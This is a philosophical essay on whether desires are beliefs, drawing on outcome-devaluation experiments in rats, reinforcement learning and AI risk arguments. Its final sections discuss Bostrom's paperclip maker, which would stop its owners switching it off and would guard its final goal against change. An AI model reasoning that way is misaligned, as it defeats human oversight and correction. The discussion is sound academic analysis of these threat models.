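A defender of the thesis can't ask people to ignore such advice, but can reasonably say that it is the kind of news that should make Invariance fail. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, goes further, arguing that Lewis's own principles imply that one of his essential assumptions is false.

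### Being sure that something is good and thinking it very good

The desire-as-belief thesis also has a simpler problem, which doesn't depend on Invariance. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, who both fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and equally certain about Bob. Saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. But the thesis equates desirability with a probability, and no probability can be twice one that is close to 1. To keep the thesis, you would have to be no more than 50 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann. With six friends overboard, the limit for each would be one in six.

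The example shows that Lewis's equation treats how sure someone is that a thing is good as if it were how good she thinks it is. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its expected goodness. To calculate the expected goodness of A, we multiply each degree of goodness the world might have by its probability given A, and add up the results. Saving both friends can then be twice as desirable as saving one, however sure you are that each rescue would be good.

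Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents can both accept this proposal, though they will disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. Stefánsson and Bradley show that the proposal follows from Jeffrey's rule, but they have to add that the content of claims such as "the world is good to degree 7" changes as a person learns. This supports Hájek and Pettit's suggestion that "good" is indexical, but not their version of the thesis, which has only two levels of goodness and so can't account for the case of Ann and Bob.

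### Desires as beliefs about reasons

A desire might be a belief even if no equation links its strength to a probability. Gregory (2017), in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, defends the view that wanting to do something is just believing that one has a normative reason to do it, that is, a consideration that counts in favour of doing it. On this view, if you think that losing your scarf gives you a reason to buy another, you want to buy another.

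This would explain why desires respond to evidence. If someone offers you a spare plane ticket to China and asks whether you want it, you think about the food, the sights and the weather. It would also explain what is wrong with Anna when green ink puts her off her sister, because she would be giving up a belief without any evidence against it.

Nothing could be both a belief and a desire if the two had opposite directions of fit towards the same claim. Gregory replies that the two directions of fit concern different claims. On his view, Anna's desire to catch the train should fit the facts about whether she has a reason to catch it, and the world should fit her desire by her catching it.

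Gregory (2018), in *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, adds an argument from the rationality of acting on desires. Evita prefers adventure to beer and beer to coffee, and she can climb in the Alps, tour a brewery or visit a café. It is rational for her to go climbing. As with Quinn's radio man, a mere disposition to act wouldn't explain this, because Evita is also disposed to squint in bright light, and that doesn't make squinting rational. It is irrational for people to act against their beliefs about what they have reason to do. If desires are such beliefs, this also explains why it is rational to act on them.

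Gregory distinguishes the feeling of hunger in the stomach from the desire to eat, to explain why hunger can look like a desire that beliefs don't control. Someone on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting to eat, and a polite guest may want to eat without feeling hungry. He similarly distinguishes having a desire from being motivated by it. A smoker who knows that she should quit but goes on smoking does want to stop, but her desire fails to motivate her, just as beer has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so.

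Animals are a harder case for him. He suggests that a cat may either believe, in some minimal way, that it has a reason to drink milk, or have only drives and no desires. The second option would make the strong thesis less interesting, because if any state that evidence couldn't change counted as a drive, all desires would be open to evidence by definition.

Archer, in *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, argues that people can believe they have a reason to do something without desiring to do it, and can desire to do it without believing they have a reason. In one example, Sam is a psychopath who enjoys torturing small animals. A university ethics course completely convinces him that he has a reason to stop, but he feels no empathy or guilt and has no desire to stop. Gregory could say that Sam has a desire that doesn't motivate him, like the smoker's. Archer replies that this gives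 us no reason to think that Sam has it. The smoker would at least say she would prefer to stop, whereas Sam would not.

In Archer's other case, someone believes that it would be wrong to sabotage a colleague's project, and that nothing can count in favour of a wrong action. But she resents the colleague's success, and for a moment she wants to sabotage it. On Gregory's view, she believes both that she has a reason to sabotage the project and that she has none, so she is irrational. Archer thinks that a temptation like this isn't irrational if she doesn't give in to it.

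Gregory discusses a similar case, in which T. M. Scanlon wanted a new computer while judging that he had no reason to buy one. Gregory thinks Scanlon did see some reason, because a new machine would be faster and more fun, and he would presumably have taken one for free. The resentful woman may likewise see some appeal in her colleague's failure. But her considered view is that this appeal counts for nothing, and it seems harsh to call her irrational because of a passing wish.

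### Desires that resist evidence

A temptation like hers may be more like an illusion than a belief. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. On the quasi-perceptual view, a person who desires something experiences it as good, and it can still appear good to her when she believes it isn't. McCormack (2023) defends this view in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* and counts among its supporters Smithies and Weiss, who thought the radio man lacked a feeling of attraction.

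In one of McCormack's examples, someone wants a third cup of coffee before noon even though she believes it will make her feel sick. We expect people to give up a belief when they get strong evidence against it, but we don't expect a craving to disappear so quickly. McCormack thinks Gregory's view implies that desires are more responsive to evidence than they are.

Gregory thinks the quasi-perceptual view makes desires less responsive to beliefs than they are. He saw a trailer for *Conan the Barbarian* that made the film look thrilling, but he had heard it was terrible and didn't much want to see it. A trailer for *The King's Speech* made that film look dull, but he had heard it was excellent and wanted to see it. In both cases his desire followed what he believed rather than how the film appeared.

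He also argues, in *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, that preferences can be irrational but appearances can't. Someone might prefer taking the train to a conference over flying, flying over staying at home, and staying at home over taking the train. These preferences are irrational. But she wouldn't be irrational if, in a visual illusion, line A looked longer to her than line B, B longer than C, and C longer than A.

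McCormack replies that beliefs can change desires indirectly. A person has to represent something to herself before it can appear good to her, and her beliefs affect how she represents it. If she remembers that she has just brushed her teeth, she may imagine the coffee mixed with mint and stop wanting it. Beliefs can change ordinary perception in a similar way. Giulia sees two kinds of tree in a eucalyptus forest, one with round leaves and one with long leaves. Valentina explains that the round-leaved trees are young ones of the same species, and Giulia comes to see them that way.

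According to McCormack, some desires resist evidence because the capacity to recognise value works partly independently of belief. This capacity may respond especially easily to pleasure, which would explain why desires for bodily pleasures are so persistent. This is a conjecture about the brain, but it predicts which desires will be hardest to change.

The coffee example supports McCormack's view, while the film example supports Gregory's. A friend who says only that a film is excellent gives no new details to imagine, so it is less clear how the remark could change the way the film appears. Perhaps people imagine themselves enjoying it, or perhaps no single theory covers both cravings and plans for the evening.

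Either way, the strong thesis is too demanding if it requires that beliefs be able to revise every final desire. A woman who craves a third coffee, knows that it will make her sick and pours it away is no less rational than one whose craving vanishes. A more plausible version would require that beliefs be able to revise some final desires, and that a person be able to refrain from acting on the rest.

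### What the theorem rules out

Lewis's equation doesn't describe either of these theories. On the quasi-perceptual view, a desire isn't a belief, and its strength need not match the probability of anything. Gregory suggests that the strength of a desire depends on how strong the person takes her reasons to be, which is different from how sure she is that she has them.

Even if the proof is sound, it rules out only an exact match between the desirability of each thing and the probability that it is good, where "good" keeps a fixed meaning and the match holds whatever a person learns. A close or proportional match also fails, for the same reason. But beliefs about what is good can still affect desires. Suppose Anna isn't sure whether time with her sister matters for its own sake. She values a visit at 10 if it does and at 2 if it doesn't, and she thinks the two equally likely, so the visit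 is worth 6. Her experience of several weekends together then raises her probability that it does to 0.9, which makes the visit worth 9.2. The arithmetic is the same as in the late trains example, except that her belief here is about what is worth wanting.

The theorem therefore doesn't refute the strong thesis, and it doesn't affect the weak and middle theses. But Anna's change of mind doesn't establish the strong thesis either. A Humean could say that she always wanted whatever matters for its own sake, and that her new belief combined with this desire without changing it. Millgram could reply that "whatever matters" is another dummy goal, like happiness. The same disagreement could arise over a machine that was uncertain about its own objective. Decision theory can't settle the disagreement, because the visit is worth 9.2 on both descriptions.

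## Rats and reinforcement learners

Decision theory takes the values of outcomes as given, so it doesn't explain how an agent comes to value one thing rather than another. Psychologists can study this in rats. They can make a food worse for a rat without changing what the rat has learned about getting it, then see whether the rat still works for the food.

### Outcome devaluation

In the basic experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, usually by letting the rat eat some and injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Psychologists call this step outcome devaluation. In the final step, called an extinction test, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

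The test has to take place without food. If the lever still delivered pellets, the rat might press, taste a pellet it now disliked and press less afterwards, which would show only that bad results discourage pressing. When no pellets arrive, a rat that presses less must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are nasty.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, and also gave them a second type that didn't depend on pressing. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. Adams and Dickinson then gave an experimental group an aversion to the food it had pressed for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than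 the control group in the extinction test.

Later tests confirmed that the two groups had acquired about equally strong aversions, so the illness alone can't explain the difference. If the sight of the lever simply triggered pressing, the two groups should have pressed equally often. The experimental rats' pressing apparently depended on some inner state that stood for the food they were going to get.

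### Dickinson's two criteria

Anthony Dickinson and Cecilia Heyes turned this kind of experiment into a test of whether an animal acts intentionally. Their 1993 proposal, which Hurley explains in *Making sense of animals*, has two criteria. An action must be sensitive to whether it brings about the outcome (the belief criterion) and to whether the outcome is still a goal (the desire criterion).

Lever pressing meets the belief criterion, because rats press less when pressing stops being a way to get food. Walking up to the place where food usually arrives doesn't meet it, because rats keep approaching even when an experimenter makes approaching cancel the food. Salivating is similar, since an animal doesn't salivate in order to get food. Psychologists call such responses Pavlovian, and use the term "instrumental" for actions that an animal learns because of their results.

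Actions may stop meeting the desire criterion. After a lot of practice, rats can go on pressing the lever at the same rate even when the food has lost its value and they have had a chance to find this out. Psychologists then call the pressing a habit. The man who kept turning right towards a closed bus station was in a similar position, though he soon noticed his mistake.

More practice doesn't always make rats less sensitive to a food's value, however. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained three groups of 10 or 11 rats to press a lever for food for 2, 8 or 16 days. The rats then had an hour to eat either ordinary chow or the food they had worked for, before a three-minute test in which pressing the lever produced no food. Filling up on the food they had worked for affected pressing only in the rats trained for 8 days.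 The usual account of habits fits the insensitivity after 16 days, but not the insensitivity after 2 days. The early insensitivity suggests that a rat may need some time to connect an action with a particular result.

Meeting both criteria may not require anything as sophisticated as human beliefs and desires. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that learned associations can capture belief-desire psychology. For example, the thought of a goal may call to mind an action that has produced it before, or the thought of an action may call to mind its result. This doesn't count against applying the theses to rats, since an association between pressing and pellets can play part of the role of a belief. But the association can hold much less information than Anna's belief about the timetable, which includes a day, a time and the fact that there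 is no other train.

### Tasting the food again

The rats in the 1981 experiment had several rounds of eating and illness, so they tasted the food again after it had first made them ill, which turned out to matter. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a later experiment, published by Balleine and Dickinson in 1991, that separated the illness from the tasting.

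One explanation was that sugar became a signal of coming illness, in which case a single illness should be enough to reduce pressing. The other was that the illness left only a latent association, which made the sugar taste bad the next time the rat tried it. The rat would then have to taste the sugar again before its pressing changed.

The experimenters let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar water in a single session. They injected some rats with lithium chloride straight afterwards, which gave them an aversion to the sugar, and injected others after a delay, which caused no aversion. Before the extinction test, some rats in each group drank the sugar water again and others drank plain water.

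| Injection | Drink before the test | Pressing reduced by the illness? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the session | Sugar water | Yes |
| Straight after the session | Plain water | No |
| After a delay | Sugar water | No |
| After a delay | Plain water | No |

The top row is an example of what Balleine and Dickinson called incentive learning. An animal learns how good an outcome is by experiencing it directly, and until then its actions reflect the old value.

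Changes in hunger and thirst have a similar effect. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for pellets. When tested after being well fed, they pressed as much as hungry rats did, unless they had already eaten the pellets while full. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes another experiment, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sugar water. When the rats later became thirsty, they worked harder for the sugar water only if they had already drunk it while thirsty.

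People are sometimes like this too. The blog post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* retells Dickinson's story about a holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine in the evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the melons, and when he put a piece in his mouth he gagged.

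Dickinson wasn't irrational to set off, because he had no belief that watermelon would now disgust him. If a friend who understood taste aversions had told him on the way that it would, he could have turned back without tasting anything. A rat can't learn from an explanation. The goal that guides its pressing is impressible, but in these experiments only one kind of experience changed it.

Hurley instead says that the rats already know, in some sense, that they no longer like sugar, because they approach the food tray less as soon as the illness has spoiled the food for them. Tasting the sugar then reminds them. This would make the rats more like the blue-minimizing robot, whose side module had information that the laser could not use. But Dickinson didn't know at breakfast that he would feel nauseous at the stall. Likewise, a rat that reacts only near the food need not have knowledge that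 it could use elsewhere.

The difference between approaching food and working for it also helps to explain a conflicting result. Robert Rescorla found that a single illness reduced lever pressing and chain pulling even though the rats had not tasted the food since. Balleine and colleagues point out that their rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the sugar, whereas Rescorla's apparatus had no panel. In their experiments, rats pushed the panel less after the illness whether or not they had tasted the sugar again. Perhaps tasting the food again matters only for actions that come some way before eating.

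They tested this with 16 rats, half trained to press a lever and then pull a chain, and half trained to do the reverse. After one session with sugar water, eight rats had their injection immediately and eight had it six hours later. The next day, both groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second action less. In a second experiment, all the rats had the injection immediately. Tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second. The groups were small, but the same researchers had seen the same pattern when they changed rats' hunger instead of making them ill.

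### The salt cue

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes an experiment in which rats changed their behaviour before tasting anything. The researchers put a metal lever through the wall of a rat's cage, together with a sound, and then squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

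After at least 50 pairings with each taste, the rats received injections that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage. None of them had ever been short of salt. The next day the levers appeared without any squirts. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it over ten times more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change.

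The rats had always found such strong salt disgusting. When Robinson and Berridge later squirted it into their mouths again, the rats licked their lips and paws, as they did for sugar. They did not approach the lever any more intensely after this, so they had nothing left to learn about its value. Once their salt levels had returned to normal, the lever became partly repellent again, though they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

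This looks like the opposite of incentive learning. Thirsty rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty before they worked harder for it, but salt-starved rats didn't need to taste salt while deprived of it. *Motivational control of goal-directed action* attributes the difference to two separate processes. A change in bodily state can directly alter how strongly a Pavlovian cue, such as the salt lever, attracts an animal, but it alters instrumental action only through experience of the outcome in that state.

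*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* attributes the difference to time and distraction. The salt arrived the moment the lever went back into the wall, whereas a rat that works for food has to press, walk to the tray and open its flap. The post suggests that inborn brain circuits connect bodily needs with tastes, but respond only to tastes the animal expects very soon. This explanation fits Dickinson's morning in Sicily and the two-action experiment equally well. Both explanations must account for older findings that rats in need of salt will also work for things they associate with it. Salt may be a special case, because a lack of it can be fatal and an animal may not have time to learn what it needs.

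The rats had the same information about the lever on both days, and an injection changed how they responded to it. So the experiment is not an example of a belief changing a desire. If the attraction of the salt lever is like a setting on Ruth's dial, a change in the body turned the dial.

Approaching the lever also did the rats no good, because the lever wasn't salty and pressing it had never produced salt. Approaching a food tray is the same sort of response, and it continues even when it cancels the food. Yet it changes as soon as the food becomes nasty, sooner than lever pressing does. So knowledge about means has the least influence on the behaviour whose attraction changes most readily. This doesn't refute any of the three theses, but like Anna's reaction to the green ink, it counts against the idea that a goal becomes more rational simply by becoming easier to change.

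### Stored values and planning

Computer scientists have built some learning programs that behave rather like the rats that act from habit, and others that behave rather like the rats that act for a goal. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to choose actions that bring more reward. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) compares two ways of doing this. A "model-free" learner stores a value for each action based on past rewards. A "model-based" learner, or planner, uses a model of its surroundings to predict what each action will lead to.

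Suppose that pressing a lever brings food nine times in ten, and that food is worth 10. After long training, the model-free learner has a stored value of about 9 for pressing. After each press it updates the number by this rule:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward − old value)

The 0.2 is the learning rate, which determines how far a single result moves the stored value. If the food now becomes worthless, the stored value stays at 9 until the learner presses again. Five presses without reward then lower it to 7.2, 5.8, 4.6, 3.7 and finally about 2.9.

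The planner stores two numbers, a 0.9 chance that pressing brings food and a value of 10 for the food. It multiplies them to get the value of pressing, which is 9. When the value of food changes to 0, pressing is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the planner stops before making a useless press.

No food arrives in an extinction test, so the five unrewarded presses would have had the same effect on the model-free learner if the food had still been good. A group of such learners whose food had been spoiled would therefore press as often as a control group. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less than controls after their food was spoiled, so stored values alone can't explain their behaviour.

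Dayan and Berridge describe model-free values as "free-floating" because they can become detached from any particular outcome. The number 9 doesn't record whether pressing brings pellets, sugar or money, so it contains nothing that news about pellets could change. By the definition used here, it is hardly a goal representation, since it doesn't stand for an outcome. A state can therefore be closed to information because it represents so little, even if it is easy to change in other ways. The stored value, for example, changes with every reward but can't distinguish one food from another.

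Planning can require an enormous amount of calculation, because one action leads to many possible situations, each with further actions. Stored values are available immediately, but they take more experience to become accurate. Dayan and Berridge suggest that planning may dominate early in training and stored values later. This would explain why practice produces habits, but not why Iguchi and colleagues' rats ignored the change in their food after only two days.

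The planner has an advantage only if something updates the value of food. A planner that still remembers the food's value as 10 will calculate 9 and keep pressing, like the rats that fell ill but had not tasted the sugar again. Dayan and Berridge think the values in an animal's model may come from memories of how outcomes felt, so that an animal has to taste a food again to update them. If so, incentive learning is how a planner updates its values, and the rats' need for it doesn't show that they weren't planning.

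The salt cue is harder to explain in this way. A model-free learner would have kept a negative value for the salt lever. A planner that relied on memory would have done no better, because the rats had no memory of pleasant saltiness. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats must have combined what they knew about the lever's connection with salt with the current state of their bodies to produce a value they had never experienced. Consistent with this, Robinson and Berridge found that activity in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, increased most when the salt lever and the salt shortage occurred together.

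*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a program of this general kind. It adds to an ordinary reinforcement learner a "drive function", which measures how far the body is from its proper state. Suppose, for simplicity, that reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance. If a rat is 3 units short of salt, a drink containing 2 units reduces the distance to 1, so the reward is 2. If the rat already has the right amount, the same drink moves it 2 units away, so the reward is −2. A planner that could apply this rule to expected salt as well as tasted salt would approach the salt lever at once, without any change to the rule.

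### Is hunger a desire?

The drive function raises the question of which of a rat's states are its desires. A Humean could say that a rat has one final desire, to meet its body's needs, and that sugar is only a means. Tasting the sugar would then correct a belief about means and leave the final desire unchanged. Earlier, this kind of reply seemed weak without independent evidence of a deeper desire. In the program, the code shows that there is a deeper, fixed rule, but a rule that produces rewards may not be a desire for anything.

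Butlin (2017) argues in *Why Hunger is not a Desire* that desires differ sharply from basic drives such as hunger, partly because experiments on incentive learning show that the two influence action in different ways. If hunger were a desire for food, rats that knew pressing a lever brought food should have pressed it more as soon as they got hungry. In some experiments, they didn't do so until they had eaten the food while hungry. On Butlin's account, a desire for food pellets could guide a rat to press the lever, while hunger would influence pressing by affecting what the rat learned about the pellets.

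Matthen takes the opposite view in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, that hunger is a pure desire to eat, not derived from any other desire. His view offers a natural explanation of why some rats didn't press more when they became hungry. They wanted to eat, but they had eaten these pellets only when full, and so had not learned that pellets would satisfy their hunger. When they learned this, a new belief about means combined with a desire they already had. This is the combination reply again, and if it is right, incentive learning supports only the weak thesis.

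That explanation works less well for rats that learned to press while hungry and then went on pressing when full. If hunger was the only final desire behind their pressing, they should have stopped once they were full. The pressing wasn't simply a habit either, because eating the pellets while full reduced it. The rats seem to have had a desire for pellets that outlasted the hunger it came from. This may also be a stray desire for a means whose end has disappeared, which Cox said nobody had observed. On balance, the experiments favour Butlin's view that a desire for a food and the drive behind it are separate states, though they don't show that "desire" is the wrong word for hunger.

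If Butlin is right, the rats come closer to supporting the strong thesis. A rat that wants sugar may want it for its own sake, and tasting it can remove that desire. The state that stays fixed and explains the change would be a drive rather than a desire, so the Humean could no longer say that a more basic desire had survived. This resembles Millgram's view that people learn from pleasure what is worth wanting, except that a rat draws no conclusion about what is desirable.

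Peter Carruthers goes further and treats desires as states that can be correct or incorrect. In *Pleasure and Desire*, an article about his book *Explaining our Actions* (2025), he argues that desiring something means representing it with pleasure built into the representation. When people consider what to do, they imagine the outcome, and parts of the brain that assess value respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. Carruthers thinks these feelings represent how good or bad things are for an animal's survival and reproduction, although the animal doesn't think in those terms.

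On this account, a rat that still finds the thought of sugar pleasant after being ill has made a mistake, much as if it had misjudged a distance. Tasting the sugar corrects the mistake. Carruthers therefore denies both that a desire is an attitude towards a proposition and that its aim is to make the world match it. He gives that role to intentions, and to an automatic urge to act that accompanies a desire. If he is right, Hume's premise that a passion isn't a copy of anything is false.

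This alone would not establish the strong thesis. Suppose a woman wants her ashes scattered at sea, which will do nothing for her survival or for anyone's reproduction. By Carruthers's standard, her pleasure at the thought misrepresents the value of the scattering. If a biologist explained this and she still wanted her ashes scattered there, she would hardly be irrational. Accuracy about biological value may explain why animals have desires, but it doesn't settle which desires a rational person should give up.

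### Can rats and programs act for reasons?

Hurley thinks an agent can be rational in some domains and not in others, so a rat that goes on pressing for spoiled sugar need not lack rationality altogether. An agent acts for reasons of its own when its ends and means can be recombined, so that it can try different means to the same end or use the same means for different ends. It doesn't have to be able to apply the same reasoning everywhere. A monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C might infer that A dominates C, but be unable to make the same kind of inference about which tree has the most fruit. Hurley calls such abilities "islands of practical rationality".

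Being able to vary its means isn't enough for an agent to have reasons. A thermostat can switch the boiler on or off to keep the same temperature, but Hurley thinks nothing about its dispositions would make it wrong to pursue one target and right to pursue another. To be capable of mistakes, a creature needs more complex control over its behaviour and a history, such as evolution, that gives its behaviour a purpose. A rat has both, so pressing for spoiled sugar can count as a poor way for it to feed itself. If Hurley is right, rats can be rational within limits even though very few kinds of information can change their goals. This makes it harder to accept the strong thesis as a requirement on every rational agent.

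In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin applies similar ideas to machines. He defends calling reinforcement learners agents while not using the word for programs trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples with the answers attached. Both learn to give suitable outputs for their inputs. But a reinforcement learner also learns from what its outputs achieve, and uses their effects on later inputs to do well over a series of actions. A program that labels photographs doesn't need to do this, because its labels don't change which photograph comes next.

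In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that use a model to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a stricter condition for agency, holding that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model the results of its possible actions. A learner with only stored values has no such model, so it would have minimal agency on Butlin's account but none on the stricter one.

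A program can search ahead and model results without its final values being open to change. Suppose we permanently fix the value the planner gives food at 10. The planner could still switch from the lever to a chain if the lever broke, and stop if neither worked. Its information about means would guide it as well as before. On Butlin's view it would be a candidate for acting for reasons, but it would meet at most the weak thesis.

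Whether the fixed value is a defect depends on what else the program contains. If it also has a drive function, and spoiled food now moves it further from its proper state, it is bad at achieving what its rewards measure. It would do better if experience could change the value of food, as tasting changes the value of sugar for a rat. A designer might make the program uncertain about the reward rule, so that it had to learn the rule too. But if the program has no drive function and its goal is simply to get food, there is no further standard by which continuing to seek food is a mistake.

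## The paperclip maker

Suppose a program is far more intelligent than any person but has a goal as simple as getting food. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that we can easily imagine an artificial intelligence whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

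The paperclip maker has become the standard example. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) retells the story of a paperclip company that happens to be the first to build a machine with real intelligence. The machine designs a better version of itself, which designs a better one still, and the last of them turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It does this to people too, because they contain useful material and not because it feels any malice towards them.

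The paperclip maker doesn't have the blue-minimizing robot's problem, because everything it knows affects what it does. If it runs short of iron, it will want to dig a mine. If it learns that its owners plan to switch it off, it will want to stop them. Bostrom notes that even a machine that wanted only 32 paperclips might use endless resources checking and rechecking that it had really made 32. The paperclip maker therefore meets the weak thesis as well as any agent could. But it is hard to see what it could learn that would make it stop wanting paperclips.

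### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis states that almost any final goal could in principle go with almost any level of intelligence. The few exceptions include very simple systems, which wouldn't have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and intelligent machines that urgently want to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think it requires more. For example, Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man might still be an excellent planner, which is all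 that the orthogonality thesis requires.

A defender of the strong thesis can therefore accept orthogonality and say that the paperclip maker is extremely intelligent but not rational. The strong thesis conflicts with orthogonality only if practical rationality is just skill at planning, as instrumentalists believe. The paperclip maker would then be a rational agent whose final goal no fact about paperclips could change, and the strong thesis would be false. But the example can't persuade anyone who isn't already an instrumentalist, because the two sides disagree about whether such a machine would be rational.

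Hume's view that beliefs alone don't motivate supports orthogonality, because it implies that a machine could know everything about what is good without wanting any of it. Bostrom thinks orthogonality could be true even if Hume was wrong. The machine might want paperclips so much that no motive produced by its beliefs could compete. It might be highly intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate. Or it might be so unlike us that nothing in it corresponded to a belief or a desire. The first possibility means that the strong thesis would not guarantee safe machines. The machine's beliefs could give it new final desires, as the thesis requires, but it would still turn us into paperclips because it wanted them more.

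The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for using Bostrom's arguments to suggest that hostile machines are likely, when the arguments show only that such machines are possible. The criticism is fair in a discussion of risk, but it matters less here, because a claim about what rationality requires is false if there could be even one rational agent that doesn't meet the requirement.

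### Why the machine would protect its goal

Bostrom also argues that an intelligent agent would usually try to keep its final goals. Suppose the paperclip maker expects to produce a million paperclips a day as long as it wants them, and none if its goal changes. The change would be a loss by the standard of its present goal, so it has a reason to prevent it, just as it has a reason to prevent a fire in the factory. Bostrom calls this motive "goal-content integrity". He adds that it covers only final goals, since an intelligent agent will often want to change its subgoals when it learns something new. So this argument also assumes the weak thesis.

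Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes what would happen if something made the machine consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. The machine would still have its original goal when it compared the two, so it would judge them by the number of paperclips each would produce. By that standard, keeping its original goal is better.

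The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some further measure. Like the Humean's claim that Ruth wanted enjoyment all along, this answer needs independent evidence of the deeper goal. With a machine, we may be able to find that evidence in the code. Häggström's description is correct if the programmers wrote the further measure into it, but we would have no reason to accept that description if they wrote nothing of the kind and the machine changed anyway.

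Bostrom and Häggström both allow exceptions. According to Bostrom, an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it, or drop part of a complicated goal that took up more memory than it was worth. It might also have goals about its own goals, such as the goal of becoming compassionate. People sometimes change in similar ways. Someone who doesn't care much for children may decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake.

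In Häggström's exception, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and can read its code. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker does so, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maker works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that this reasoning might not work on a machine that followed functional decision theory, a recent and controversial theory designed partly to help agents resist blackmail.

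In this story a belief changes a final goal, so the paperclip maker seems to meet the strong thesis as well. But the belief is about the benefits of no longer wanting paperclips, not about whether paperclips are worth having. It resembles the belief Dan would have if someone offered him £1,000 to take an interest in bottle tops. To exclude the paperclip maker, the strong thesis must require that beliefs about the object of a final desire be able to count against that desire. This stronger requirement does conflict with goal-content integrity, because it requires a rational agent to be open to beliefs that, according to Bostrom's argument, the agent has a reason to prevent from having any effect.

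### Reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021) think in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the paperclip story relies on two senses of "intelligence". In their reconstruction, the argument that such a machine could wipe out humanity has two premises.

1. Superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect, and people could not control them.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

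Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The machine in premise 1 has general intelligence like a human's, but greater. Premise 2 is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. People can also reflect on their goals and revise them, so we would expect a machine with greater general intelligence to be able to do the same. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the premises.

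Müller and Cannon consider the objection that instrumental intelligence would be dangerous enough. They answer that a machine is dangerous only if it can look beyond its immediate task. A chess program that considers nothing but the board can't harm anyone. An adult playing chess with a child can remember that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Defenders of the argument imagine a machine with some of this breadth, which could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning.

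Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim is different from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes someone less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, a machine that only wants to win games of Go can consider the claim that, other things being equal, killing everyone has negative utility. It will reject this claim because it takes "utility" to mean games won, and killing everyone doesn't affect that number if other things are equal.

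The reply depends on what the machine means by "utility". Häggström recognises that the word could instead mean something that doesn't depend on the machine's goal, such as the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world. The machine might then agree that killing everyone has negative utility. But it would not follow that the machine cared about pleasure and suffering, and the old dispute about whether a belief can motivate action without a desire would remain.

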